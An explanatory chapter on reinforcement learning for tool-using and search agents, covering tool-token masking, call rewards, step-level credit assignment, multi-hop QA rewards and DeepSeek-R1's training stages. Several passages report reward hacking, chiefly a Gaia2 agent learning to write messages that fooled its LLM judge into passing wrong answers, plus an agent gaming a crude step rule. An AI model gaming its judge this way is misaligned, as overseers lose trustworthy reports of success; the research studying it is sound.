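A *tool* is a program that the model can call by writing its name and arguments in an agreed format. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use tools when translating engineers' requirements into a formal language with exact times and quantities. A requirement might be that at some point within half an hour, an aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more. A rollout for this requirement could go as follows.

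1. The model reasons that it needs the time limit in seconds, and writes a call to a tool that converts durations.
2. The training system pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result, 1,800, to the text.
3. The model reads the result and continues. It calls a unit converter for the altitude and again for the speed, and gets 3,048 metres and 102.89 metres per second.
4. The model writes the final formula, which requires both conditions to hold together at some moment between 0 and 1,800 seconds.

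The model determines which calculations to do and how to combine them, and the tools do the arithmetic. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, 73% of the 28,880 examples need at least one such calculation.

### Leaving the tool's tokens out of the loss

The text of this rollout has two authors. If $M$ is the set of positions where the model wrote the token and $O$ is the set where a tool did, the probability of the whole rollout $\tau$ is

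$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t \in M} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{t \in O} p_{\text{tool}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The policy gradient needs the gradient of the logarithm of this probability. The tool's behaviour doesn't depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so the second product drops out. The training program therefore multiplies each token's term by a *mask* $m_t$, which is 1 for the model's tokens and 0 for the tool's:

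$$\sum_t m_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The tool's tokens don't count as the model's actions, but they stay in the text it reads and so still influence what it writes next.

Without the mask, a successful rollout would make the model more likely to write "1,800" itself after calling the duration tool, so it could learn to make up results instead of waiting for them. A failed rollout would make the model less likely to predict a correct result. Long outputs make this worse. If a model writes 200 tokens and a test run returns 1,800 tokens of error messages, nine tenths of the terms in an unmasked update come from text the model didn't write. The KL penalty, the probability ratios used for clipping, and any division by response length need the same mask.

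### Rewarding the calls

A reward for tool use often adds a term for valid calls to the correctness and format rewards described earlier. A simple version is

$$R = v + 0.1 f + 0.1 c,$$

where $v$ and $f$ are the correctness and format rewards, each 1 or 0, and $c$ is the share of calls that name a real tool and give it usable arguments. A correct rollout with two valid calls earns 1.2. If one of the calls has a malformed argument, it earns 1.15. A wrong answer with good layout and valid calls earns 0.2, so a model that can't yet solve the task still learns to operate the tools.

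Defining $c$ as a share limits the reward a model can get from extra calls. If each valid call earned 0.1 instead, fifteen pointless calls would earn 1.5, more than the correct result. But $c$ still measures only whether the calls work. Converting the aircraft's altitude to miles is a valid call, but it doesn't help if the formula needs metres.

Ye and colleagues cap the reward for intermediate steps according to whether the final formula is correct, which limits how much reward a plausible series of calls can receive when it ends in the wrong formula. They give this reward only to the part of the rollout before the reasoning becomes invalid.

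### One result for dozens of actions

The mask selects which tokens to train on, but it doesn't show which calls caused the result. If a wrong call at turn 3 makes the attempt fail, an outcome reward penalizes it as much as the dozens of correct actions after it. Chenchen Zhang lists several reasons why this is harder to fix than in mathematics. The model may not see everything that matters in its environment, the training system may be unable to return to an earlier state and try another action, and intermediate steps often can't be checked.

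What counts as a correct step may be unclear. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, give the example of a web user who clicks the wrong button and then goes back, which does almost no harm. Another step may look like a detour but be necessary, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment on it.

Much of the research on this problem uses two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks, such as heating a potato and putting it away, and each attempt can take up to 50 steps. In WebShop, the model has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction.

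### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization), uses the fact that different attempts at the same task often pass through the same room or web page. It has four steps.

1. Sample a group of attempts and compute each one's advantage from its final result, as GRPO does.
2. Find every environment state that occurs more than once, within one attempt or across several, and collect the actions taken there.
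3. Give each action a *discounted return*, which is the later reward multiplied by $\gamma$ for every step that passes before it arrives.
4. Normalise these returns within each state and add the result to the attempt's advantage.

Their WebShop example has one page of search results and two attempts. In the first attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second attempt, it clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. With $\gamma = 0.95$, and assuming the agent buys the first item immediately after opening it, the step advantages are as follows.

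| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open the second item | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets a clearly positive value because the agent recovered from it within two steps. GiGPO scores an action by what followed it, so it will discourage the detour only if other attempts go straight to the right item.

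Over three runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GiGPO succeeded on an average of 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 67.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. The GiGPO figures are for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GiGPO needs no additional rollouts, and its extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step.

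Attempts that begin differently never share the same text, but they can reach the same state of the environment. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred. But WebShop's page text doesn't show which options the agent has already selected, so buying may be right on one visit to a page and wrong on another, even though the page looks the same. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that exact matches may be hard to find in complex environments. If no state recurs, their method reduces to GRPO. This could happen in a software repository, since two attempts rarely leave all the files in exactly the same condition.

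### Learning to score an agent's steps

A learned scorer can judge an action even if no other attempt has reached the same state. Xi and colleagues train a PRM to estimate the chance that an attempt will succeed after each action, which they call *promise*. They also train the difference between its estimates for neighbouring actions to match the change in that chance, which they call *progress*. If $Q_t$ is the target for the chance of success after action $t$ and $M_t$ is the scorer's estimate, the loss for that action is

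$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M_t - Q_t)^2 + \beta\big((M_t - M_{t-1}) - (Q_t - Q_{t-1})\big)^2.$$

Suppose the targets for two consecutive actions are 0.5 and 0.6. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 are both too high by 0.1, but the progress between them is right, so only the first term penalises them. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 are equally far off, but they fall where the targets rise, so the second term penalises them too.

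Math-Shepherd would estimate $Q_t$ by completing the attempt several times from each action. Xi and colleagues avoid these extra completions by using generalized advantage estimation, as PPO does. The target for an action combines the scorer's estimate before that action with the changes in its later estimates. The target for the last action is the actual result.

The main test of the scorer was to use it to guide a search. At each step, the search keeps the eight most promising partial attempts and tries eight possible next actions for each. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reached 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 57.0% when an outcome reward model guided the same search. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the results were 56.7% and 43.3%. These gains come from choosing actions at test time, so they don't show how much the policy would learn from the scorer's output.

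AgentPRM uses step scores to train the policy. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, estimates the value of each action from extra rollouts and reports that 3-billion-parameter models trained this way beat GPT-4o on ALFWorld. This result shows that small trained agents can be strong, but it doesn't measure the gain over training on outcomes alone.

### Asking a general model about each step

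Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, train no scorer at all. They send the log of each attempt to an existing commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. For every step, they ask whether it made progress towards completing the task. If $p$ is the answer for one step, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group, the step's advantage becomes

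$$A = A_{\text{RL}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)},$$

where $A_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual advantage from GRPO or another method and $w$ is a weight. The lower limit of 0.1 stops the formula from magnifying tiny differences when all the scores are nearly equal.

The added term matters most when every attempt in a group fails. In the first training step, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. The only other signal in these groups was a small deduction for invalid actions. In one failed group, whose task involved a potato, the model gave high scores to opening the fridge and taking the potato out, and near-zero scores to actions that had no effect.

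The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model after training. "Unseen" means ALFWorld tasks in rooms that were not in the training set.

| Training method | ALFWorld (%) | ALFWorld, unseen (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 86.6 | 66.1 |
| GRPO + step judgements | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.2 |
| GiGPO + step judgements | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.6 |

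Step judgements raised GRPO's score by 23.7 points on ALFWorld, 29.2 in unseen ALFWorld rooms and 13.1 on WebShop. Part of the 23.7-point gain may come from a weak baseline, because GRPO scored 66.3% in this rerun, while Feng and colleagues reported 72.8% with the same model. The WebShop scores are also limited evidence of performance on new tasks, because Fan and colleagues found that 91% of the goals in the usual validation set also occur in training. Their method still outperformed GRPO on a separate set of goals excluded from training.

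The judging model also gets a lot of help. The log shows whether the attempt succeeded, although on ALFWorld the model's scores depended much more on the kind of step than on the outcome. The question defines what counts as progress in each environment, such as opening a place the agent hasn't searched yet. For WebShop, the researchers chose the wording from four versions after trial runs. The method therefore requires someone who can describe good steps in the environment, though it doesn't require step labels.

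Even when steps are scored sensibly, comparing them all with one overall average can discourage useful actions. On WebShop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong products, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46 and all steps together averaged 0.20. A purchase that scores 0.15 is better than most purchases but below the overall average, so training would discourage it. In trial runs, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases.

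This risk arises because the added scores, unlike the progress rewards in the previous section, don't cancel out over an attempt, so they can change which policy is best. When the researchers replaced the model's judgement with a cruder rule that credited any new, valid action that had an effect, the agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule but didn't help complete the task. After 60 training steps, it succeeded on 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the model's judgements. Each figure comes from a single run.

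### When an agent fools its judge

Fan and colleagues saw no such exploitation of the judging model in their experiments, but it has happened elsewhere. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps, where an agent might have to reschedule a meeting or order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. Its verifier ignores actions that only look something up and compares every action that changes something with a reference list written by people. Code checks exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges whether free text has the right meaning. The verifier also checks the order and timing of the actions, and the agent succeeds only if everything matches.

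This is stricter than checking the final state of the phone. It distinguishes an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. But it also rejects reasonable alternatives, such as sending the right message through a different app.

On 450 human-labelled attempts, the verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. When a language model judged whole attempts by itself, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. But the 450 attempts came from various models running the benchmark, so these figures don't show how accurate the verifier would be on attempts from a policy trained to satisfy it.

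Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the verifier checks only the final message to the user, the agent learned to write messages that made the judging model pass wrong answers. They then added the same extra check to every task, which stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

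## Training on multi-hop question answering

Training often rewards search agents for the final answer alone, as on the Gaia2 search tasks where the agent learned to fool its judge. Several multi-hop question answering datasets also record which facts lead to each answer, so researchers can base rewards on more than the final answer.

Answering a *multi-hop question* requires combining facts that are usually in different documents. An example is "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" The page about the film names the director, Steven Spielberg, and the page about Spielberg gives his birthplace, Cincinnati, Ohio. The question doesn't mention Spielberg, so a system that looks up the answer has to find his name before it can search for his page.

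Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, describe four common datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | What comes with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | About 113,000 | The sentences that support each answer |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | About 192,000 | Supporting facts and the path that connects them |
| MuSiQue | About 25,000 | The intermediate steps of each question |
| Bamboogle | 125 | Nothing |

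Each MuSiQue question joins single-step questions into a chain of two to four steps. Bamboogle consists of handwritten two-step questions. *T-Search* (2026) describes a harder benchmark, BrowseComp, where the useful search terms don't appear in the question and many documents look relevant but aren't.

### Exact match and F1

The usual outcome rewards compare the model's answer with a reference answer. *Exact match* gives 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise, typically after a program removes capital letters, punctuation and articles. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the set of words in the model's answer and $R$ the set in the reference, then

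$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}.$$

If the reference answer to the *Jaws* question is "Cincinnati", the answer "Cincinnati, Ohio" has an F1 of 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, because one of its two words is in the reference.

| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 1 | 1 |
| Cincinnati, Ohio | 0 | 0.67 |
| Spielberg was born in Cincinnati, Ohio | 0 | 0.29 |
| Not Cincinnati | 0 | 0.67 |
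| Los Angeles | 0 | 0 |

The choice of reward can determine whether an update makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose the reference answer is "Cincinnati" and a GRPO group contains "Cincinnati", "Cincinnati, Ohio" and two answers of "Los Angeles". "Cincinnati, Ohio" has an advantage of −0.58 with exact match, the same as the wrong city, but +0.58 with F1.

F1 also gives credit to some wrong answers. If the reference were "Cincinnati, Ohio", then "Columbus, Ohio" would score 0.5. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise for HotpotQA. An exact match earns a reward of 1, other answers with an F1 of at least 0.3 earn a reward in proportion to their F1, and the rest earn nothing. Under this rule, the full sentence in the table earns nothing, although it is correct.

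Neither measure depends on how the model reached its answer. Exact match would score these four rollouts as follows.

- The model looks up the director, then his birthplace, and answers "Cincinnati". It earns 1.
- The model answers "Cincinnati" from memory without searching. It earns 1.
- The model finds Spielberg but not his birthplace, and guesses "Cincinnati". It earns 1.
- The model looks up both facts and answers "Cincinnati, Ohio". It earns 0.

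Lucky guesses are more common on comparison questions, which HotpotQA also includes. If asked whether *Jaws* or *Star Wars* came out first, a model that picks at random will be right half the time.

### Search-R1

Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual baseline for this kind of training. The model reasons, writes a query between two search tags, reads the passages that a search engine returns, and repeats this until it writes an answer. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. The training program masks the retrieved text from the loss, as it does with the output of other tools.

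Later papers copy much of its setup. The training questions come from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google queries, and the search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In Liu and colleagues' version, each search returns three documents and the model can search up to four times.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) compares Search-R1 with an untrained model that reads the results of a single search. Both use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Scores are exact-match percentages.

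| Benchmark | Type | One search, untrained | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Single-hop | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 29.9 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 23.5 | 41.4 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 20.8 | 36.8 |

The average gain is 2.5 points on single-hop questions and 12.5 on multi-hop ones. Some of this probably comes from the trained model being able to search again, which the untrained model couldn't do.

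Some papers weight each benchmark equally when averaging scores and others weight each question equally, so their averages aren't directly comparable. Search-R1's seven scores average 38.5% by the first method and 43.2% by the second, because TriviaQA and PopQA have far more questions than Bamboogle.

### Models that search too little

A model has little incentive to learn to search if it can sometimes answer from memory. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on four consumer graphics cards with 144 rollouts per step. The table compares four training methods on HotpotQA. DAVID-GRPO is the paper's own method, Search-R1-v0.3 is a later version of Search-R1 that also rewards retrieval, and Tree-GRPO branches new attempts off existing ones.

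| Training method | Searches per question | All evidence found (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | 0.00 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Search-R1-v0.3 | 0.53 | 6.7 | 19.0 |
| StepSearch | 1.12 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| DAVID-GRPO | 3.05 | 31.6 | 24.8 |

The Tree-GRPO model answered about one question in eight correctly without searching. The Search-R1-v0.3 model answered 19.0% of questions correctly but found all the annotated evidence for only 6.7%, so it answered at least 12.3% correctly without finding all of it. Some of those answers may have come from other documents containing the same facts, rather than from memory or luck.

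A larger training budget didn't solve the problem. Tree-GRPO's training log, from a run with 3,072 rollouts per step, ends with an average of 1.0 valid searches per rollout, and a log for plain GRPO on the same budget ends with zero. A larger model helped more. With 7 billion parameters and the small budget, the baselines made 1.7 to 2.4 searches per question across six multi-hop benchmarks.

DAVID-GRPO's largest lead at 1.5 billion parameters was 20.2 points, on questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't answer them from memory.

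Imitation also works for teaching a model to search. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), an untrained small model averaged 1.72 searches per question. Training it to always search raised this to 2.47 with SFT and 2.84 with on-policy distillation. With 10% of search results replaced by failures, models without this training lost 12.1 points, while the two trained versions lost 2.3 and 1.7.

More searching isn't always better. In Han and colleagues' test, the StepSearch model searched about twice as often as the Search-R1-v0.3 model but got fewer answers right. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search for the information it adds. On single-hop questions, its model averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for a baseline that scored only whole rollouts. Almost all the information on these questions came from the first search. On multi-hop questions, its model averaged 2.4 searches and the baseline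 2.3.

### Rewarding the right documents

The simplest process reward for search compares the retrieved documents with those the dataset marks as evidence. StepSearch (2025) does this after every search by measuring how similar their wording is. Its supervision comes from the MuSiQue dataset, so nobody has to label the model's own steps.

According to scores that Liu and colleagues collected, StepSearch beat Search-R1 by an average of about 4 points on the four multi-hop benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model, and by about 2 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 trained on different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step reward. With the 7-billion-parameter model, StepSearch gained most on MuSiQue, the source of its training data, and did worse than Search-R1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

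Han and colleagues object that a reward based on similar wording can favor the wrong document. The page about *Jaws 2* shares many words with the page about *Jaws*, but it names a different director, Jeannot Szwarc. They also object to comparing each search with the full set of evidence, because a good search may be meant to find only part of it.

Their own reward counts documents exactly. If $D^*$ is the set of evidence documents and $D$ is everything the model retrieved during the rollout, the reward is

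$$R = \lambda\, \frac{|D \cap D^*|}{|D^*|} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{answer}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a rollout that finds the pages for *Jaws* and Spielberg and answers correctly gets a reward of 1. A correct answer from memory gets 0.5, and a wrong answer after finding only the *Jaws* page gets 0.25. The whole rollout still gets a single reward, which separates searching from guessing but doesn't show which search was useful.

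In an ablation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 16.5% with the answer reward alone and 20.0% with the evidence reward added. A further technique, which raised the average to 22.0%, applies when no attempt in a group earns full reward. The training program cuts off the best attempt after its last useful search and has the model continue from there.

### PiCA and the chance of success

PiCA (Pivot-Based Credit Assignment) gives each search its own reward. A *pivot step* is one in which the model asks a necessary sub-question and obtains its answer. For the *Jaws* question, one pivot step would find the director and another his birthplace.

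Liu and colleagues built the training data for their reward model in four steps.

1. Take about 12,000 questions with reference sub-questions and sub-answers from MuSiQue.
2. Have DeepSeek-V3 attempt each question five times with a search engine.
3. Have a language model compare each step with the references and mark it as a pivot step or not.
4. Label each attempt by whether its final answer exactly matches the reference.

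The marking rules cover how the model reads the search results as well as the query it writes. A step fails if the model overlooks the answer in the results or claims to have found something that isn't there. If a good query returns nothing useful, the step still passes as long as the model notices and searches again. The rules also require at least one failed step in every attempt with a wrong final answer, so the step labels partly depend on the outcome.

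One example question is when William C. Perry's alma mater started issuing engineering degrees. The model first considers the former US defence secretary William Perry but rules him out because his middle name was James. It then searches for William C. Perry's university, which counts as a pivot step.

From this data, a 3-billion-parameter reward model learns to estimate $f_t$, the chance that the final answer will be right after step $t$. The training loss pushes the estimate up at pivot steps and otherwise relies on the final outcome. The reward for a step is

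$$r_t = \log f_t - \log f_{t-1} = \log \frac{f_t}{f_{t-1}}.$$

This is a logarithmic version of the progress reward. If two searches raise the chance from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.8, each search gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. Plain differences would give 0.2 and 0.4, which favours the later search even though both doubled the chance. The intermediate terms again cancel in the total, leaving $\log f_T - \log f_0$ for a rollout of $T$ steps.

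Liu and colleagues add a penalty that grows from the third search onwards. When they trained with this penalty and the answer reward but without PiCA's step rewards, the model shortened its responses to avoid the penalty, and performance collapsed after about 100 training steps.

They compared PiCA with PPO trained only on outcomes. They report relative gains, from which the baseline scores below follow.

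| Model | Outcome-only PPO (%) | PiCA (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.4 | 39.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 | 45.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0 | 42.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 10.2 |

These averages count all seven benchmarks equally. The gain was smallest for the model with the best baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, raising the search limit from four to ten helped about as much as adding the step rewards. Outcome-only PPO with a limit of ten averaged 42.9%, slightly more than PiCA with a limit of four. When both had a limit of ten, PiCA led by 2.6 points.

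The gains were also smaller on the live web. PiCA scored 2.0 points higher than Search-R1 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 0.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The two scored the same on a web-browsing benchmark.

PiCA's reward model stayed accurate as the policy changed, at least over a short run. On a sample of 100 questions, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 91.6% of step labels, and on 90.5% when the attempts came from a policy trained for 100 steps.

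### Learning which facts are useful

FactAgent, the method in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, needs no reference sub-answers. After a search, its model can store short facts, such as "Spielberg – directed – *Jaws*". The model then works from the question, the stored facts and the latest search results, without rereading its earlier searches. FactAgent treats a step as good if it records a fact found mostly in successful attempts.

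The training program groups facts with the same meaning, using a similarity score and rules that keep apart facts with different numbers or a "not". For each group of facts $C$, it counts the attempts $N$ that recorded one of them and the successes $S$ among those attempts. The utility of the fact is

$$V(C) = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar{R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the success rate of all attempts at the question. The added constants keep a fact that appears in only one attempt from getting an extreme value. Suppose three of six attempts at the *Jaws* question succeed.

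| Recorded fact | Attempts | Successes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg directed *Jaws* | 4 | 3 | +0.20 |
| Spielberg was born in Cincinnati | 3 | 3 | +0.38 |
| Szwarc directed *Jaws 2* | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |

The program adds up the utilities of the distinct facts in the store and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. The reward for recording a fact is the change in this result. An attempt that records the first two facts in order earns 0.20 and then 0.32. The search that found each fact receives a fifth of that fact's reward. Rewording a stored fact earns nothing, provided the program detects that the meaning is the same.

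These values measure association, so an irrelevant fact that happens to appear in successful attempts also receives credit. When all attempts fail, a fact recorded once has a utility of +0.25, while one recorded in all six attempts has +0.07. The reward therefore encourages the model to record facts that few attempts record, whether or not they help. When all attempts succeed, the signs of these utilities reverse.

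On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the fact rewards raised FactAgent's average exact match from 40.5% to 51.2%, with each question counting equally. The gain was 14.4 points on multi-hop questions and 8.0 on single-hop ones. The outcome-only version was a weak baseline, scoring below Search-R1's 43.2%. It had to learn to record facts from a reward that gave no direct credit for it, so part of the 10.7-point gain may come from fixing a difficulty that FactAgent's format created. With the fact rewards, FactAgent beat the best competing method by 3.2 points.

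### A cold start that prevented collapse

The same study tested a cold start, a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected 600 of the base model's attempts that reached the correct answer, recorded facts and followed the required format.

| Training | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9 |
| Cold start only | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.2 |
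| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 49.5 |

Without the cold start, training occasionally collapsed and the model wrote garbled commands that the system couldn't run. This never happened after a cold start. The final score was 1.7 points lower with the cold start, but that difference may be too small to show that it did harm. The cold start taught the model a reliable format using solutions the model could already produce.

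Han and colleagues' smaller model depended much more on its start. Without examples, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero on every benchmark after reinforcement learning. Mixing just four expert attempts into the early GRPO groups prevented this. (The next section discusses cold starts more generally.)

### Are supporting facts better than step labels?

In some ways, process rewards suit multi-hop questions better than they suit mathematics. A program can check whether a search returned the page about Spielberg by comparing document names, but it has no similar way to check that 9 + 6 is the wrong sum for the pens problem. Even experts often disagree about where a mathematical solution goes wrong, as they did when labelling ProcessBench.

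Known evidence can also improve training without being part of the reward. *Search-GRT* (2026) restricts retrieval during training, using 300 relevant documents for each piece of ground-truth information. It reports a relative improvement of more than 40% over Search-R1 on multi-hop questions with a 3-billion-parameter model.

But the annotations usually record only one route to the answer. A page about notable people from Cincinnati could also give Spielberg's birthplace, yet a reward based on the annotated pages would give no credit for finding it. Mathematics has the same problem when a solution differs from the reference. A model can also find the right page without using it. PiCA's marking rules address this, but they need a language model to judge what the policy did with the results, which reintroduces the errors of learned judges.

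The annotations also may not need to come from people. Han and colleagues trained one version of their models on HotpotQA's human-annotated evidence and another on questions and evidence built automatically from links between Wikipedia pages. The two versions' average scores differed by at most 1.6 points, and neither was consistently better. FactAgent improved on its baseline without any annotated evidence.

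*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses only final rewards. Its method starts several continuations from the same point in an attempt and credits each turn according to how its continuations end. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method scored 4.97 points higher than GRPO on research tasks that need many searches. It also changed the update rule, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

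Annotated facts therefore make it easier to reward a model for finding evidence than for reasoning from it. *T-Search* takes this separation furthest by using a model that only searches and returns a ranked list of passages for another model to answer from. Researchers can then measure the search model by the share of known evidence it finds.

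## How the training stages are ordered and combined

Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and preference training, because each leaves problems that another can fix. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model was strong at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek trained the model's successor, R1, in four stages.

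### DeepSeek-R1's four stages

| Stage | Input | Training signal | Fault it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Thousands of cleaned-up R1-Zero traces | SFT loss | Unreadable reasoning in mixed languages |
| First reinforcement learning | Questions with checkable answers | Answer checks, plus a reward for using one language | Accuracy still limited by the small cold start |
| Second SFT | About 800,000 samples, a quarter of them not about reasoning | SFT loss | Weak writing and software engineering |
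| Second reinforcement learning | Checkable questions and general requests | Answer checks, language reward and preference rewards | Unhelpful or unsafe answers |

For the cold start, the team had R1-Zero answer each prompt several times and kept the readable responses with correct answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, then translated any mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. R1-Zero had given only a result after its reasoning, so V3 also added a short worked solution.

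The questions for reinforcement learning included 26,000 on mathematics, 17,000 on competitive programming, 22,000 on science and 15,000 on logic. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The second SFT stage could cover a wider range of questions. When rules couldn't match an answer to the reference, V3 judged whether it was right.

Both SFT stages started from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. As in STaR, they used solutions generated by R1-Zero and by the policy from the first round of reinforcement learning, but not those models' parameters.

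*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1-Zero run used the most compute, at 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for training R1. These figures exclude pretraining the base model.

### Rewarding a single language

The base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and an answer check doesn't penalise a policy for switching between them. In both rounds of reinforcement learning, the team therefore added a *language-consistency reward*:

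$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}.$$

A 200-word trace with 20 words in the wrong language earns a language reward of 0.9. A correct answer earns 1, so if the formatting is equally good, a correct answer with reasoning entirely in the wrong language earns the same total as an incorrect answer with reasoning entirely in the right language.

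As with the format reward, GRPO can magnify small differences in the language reward. If all four attempts at a question are right and their language rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the attempt that mixed languages gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single wrong answer would get among three right ones.

The team tested the reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but kept to one language with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The team accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read.

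### Where preference training returns

The second round of reinforcement learning used two learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and the safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, whereas InstructGPT's came from human contractors. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also made sure the preferred and rejected answers were about equally long across the dataset, to avoid teaching the model to favour length.

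The helpfulness model scored only the final summary in each response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. However, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a reward based on the summary still changes the probability of the reasoning that came before it. The safety model scored both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content can appear in the reasoning too.

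To limit reward hacking, the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run with this problem, in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. The preference pairs contained no reasoning questions, so the reward model had little basis for judging whether a program worked.

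The plot is limited evidence. It shows that the policy's coding skill fell as its reward rose, but not what the policy wrote to earn that reward or whether people would have found its general answers less helpful. R1 also kept its answer checks for reasoning questions during the last 400 steps, which gave the policy an incentive to preserve those skills.

### What each stage added

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, Aider tests code editing, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model rates the tested model's answers above a reference model's. Codeforces scores are competition ratings, and the rest are percentages.

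| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | First RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Codeforces | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics. It was a fresh copy of the base model trained on a few thousand traces, so it lacked R1-Zero's long training. The first round of reinforcement learning closed most of the gap with R1-Zero on AIME and barely changed instruction following. The second SFT stage added software engineering data and produced the largest gain on Aider.

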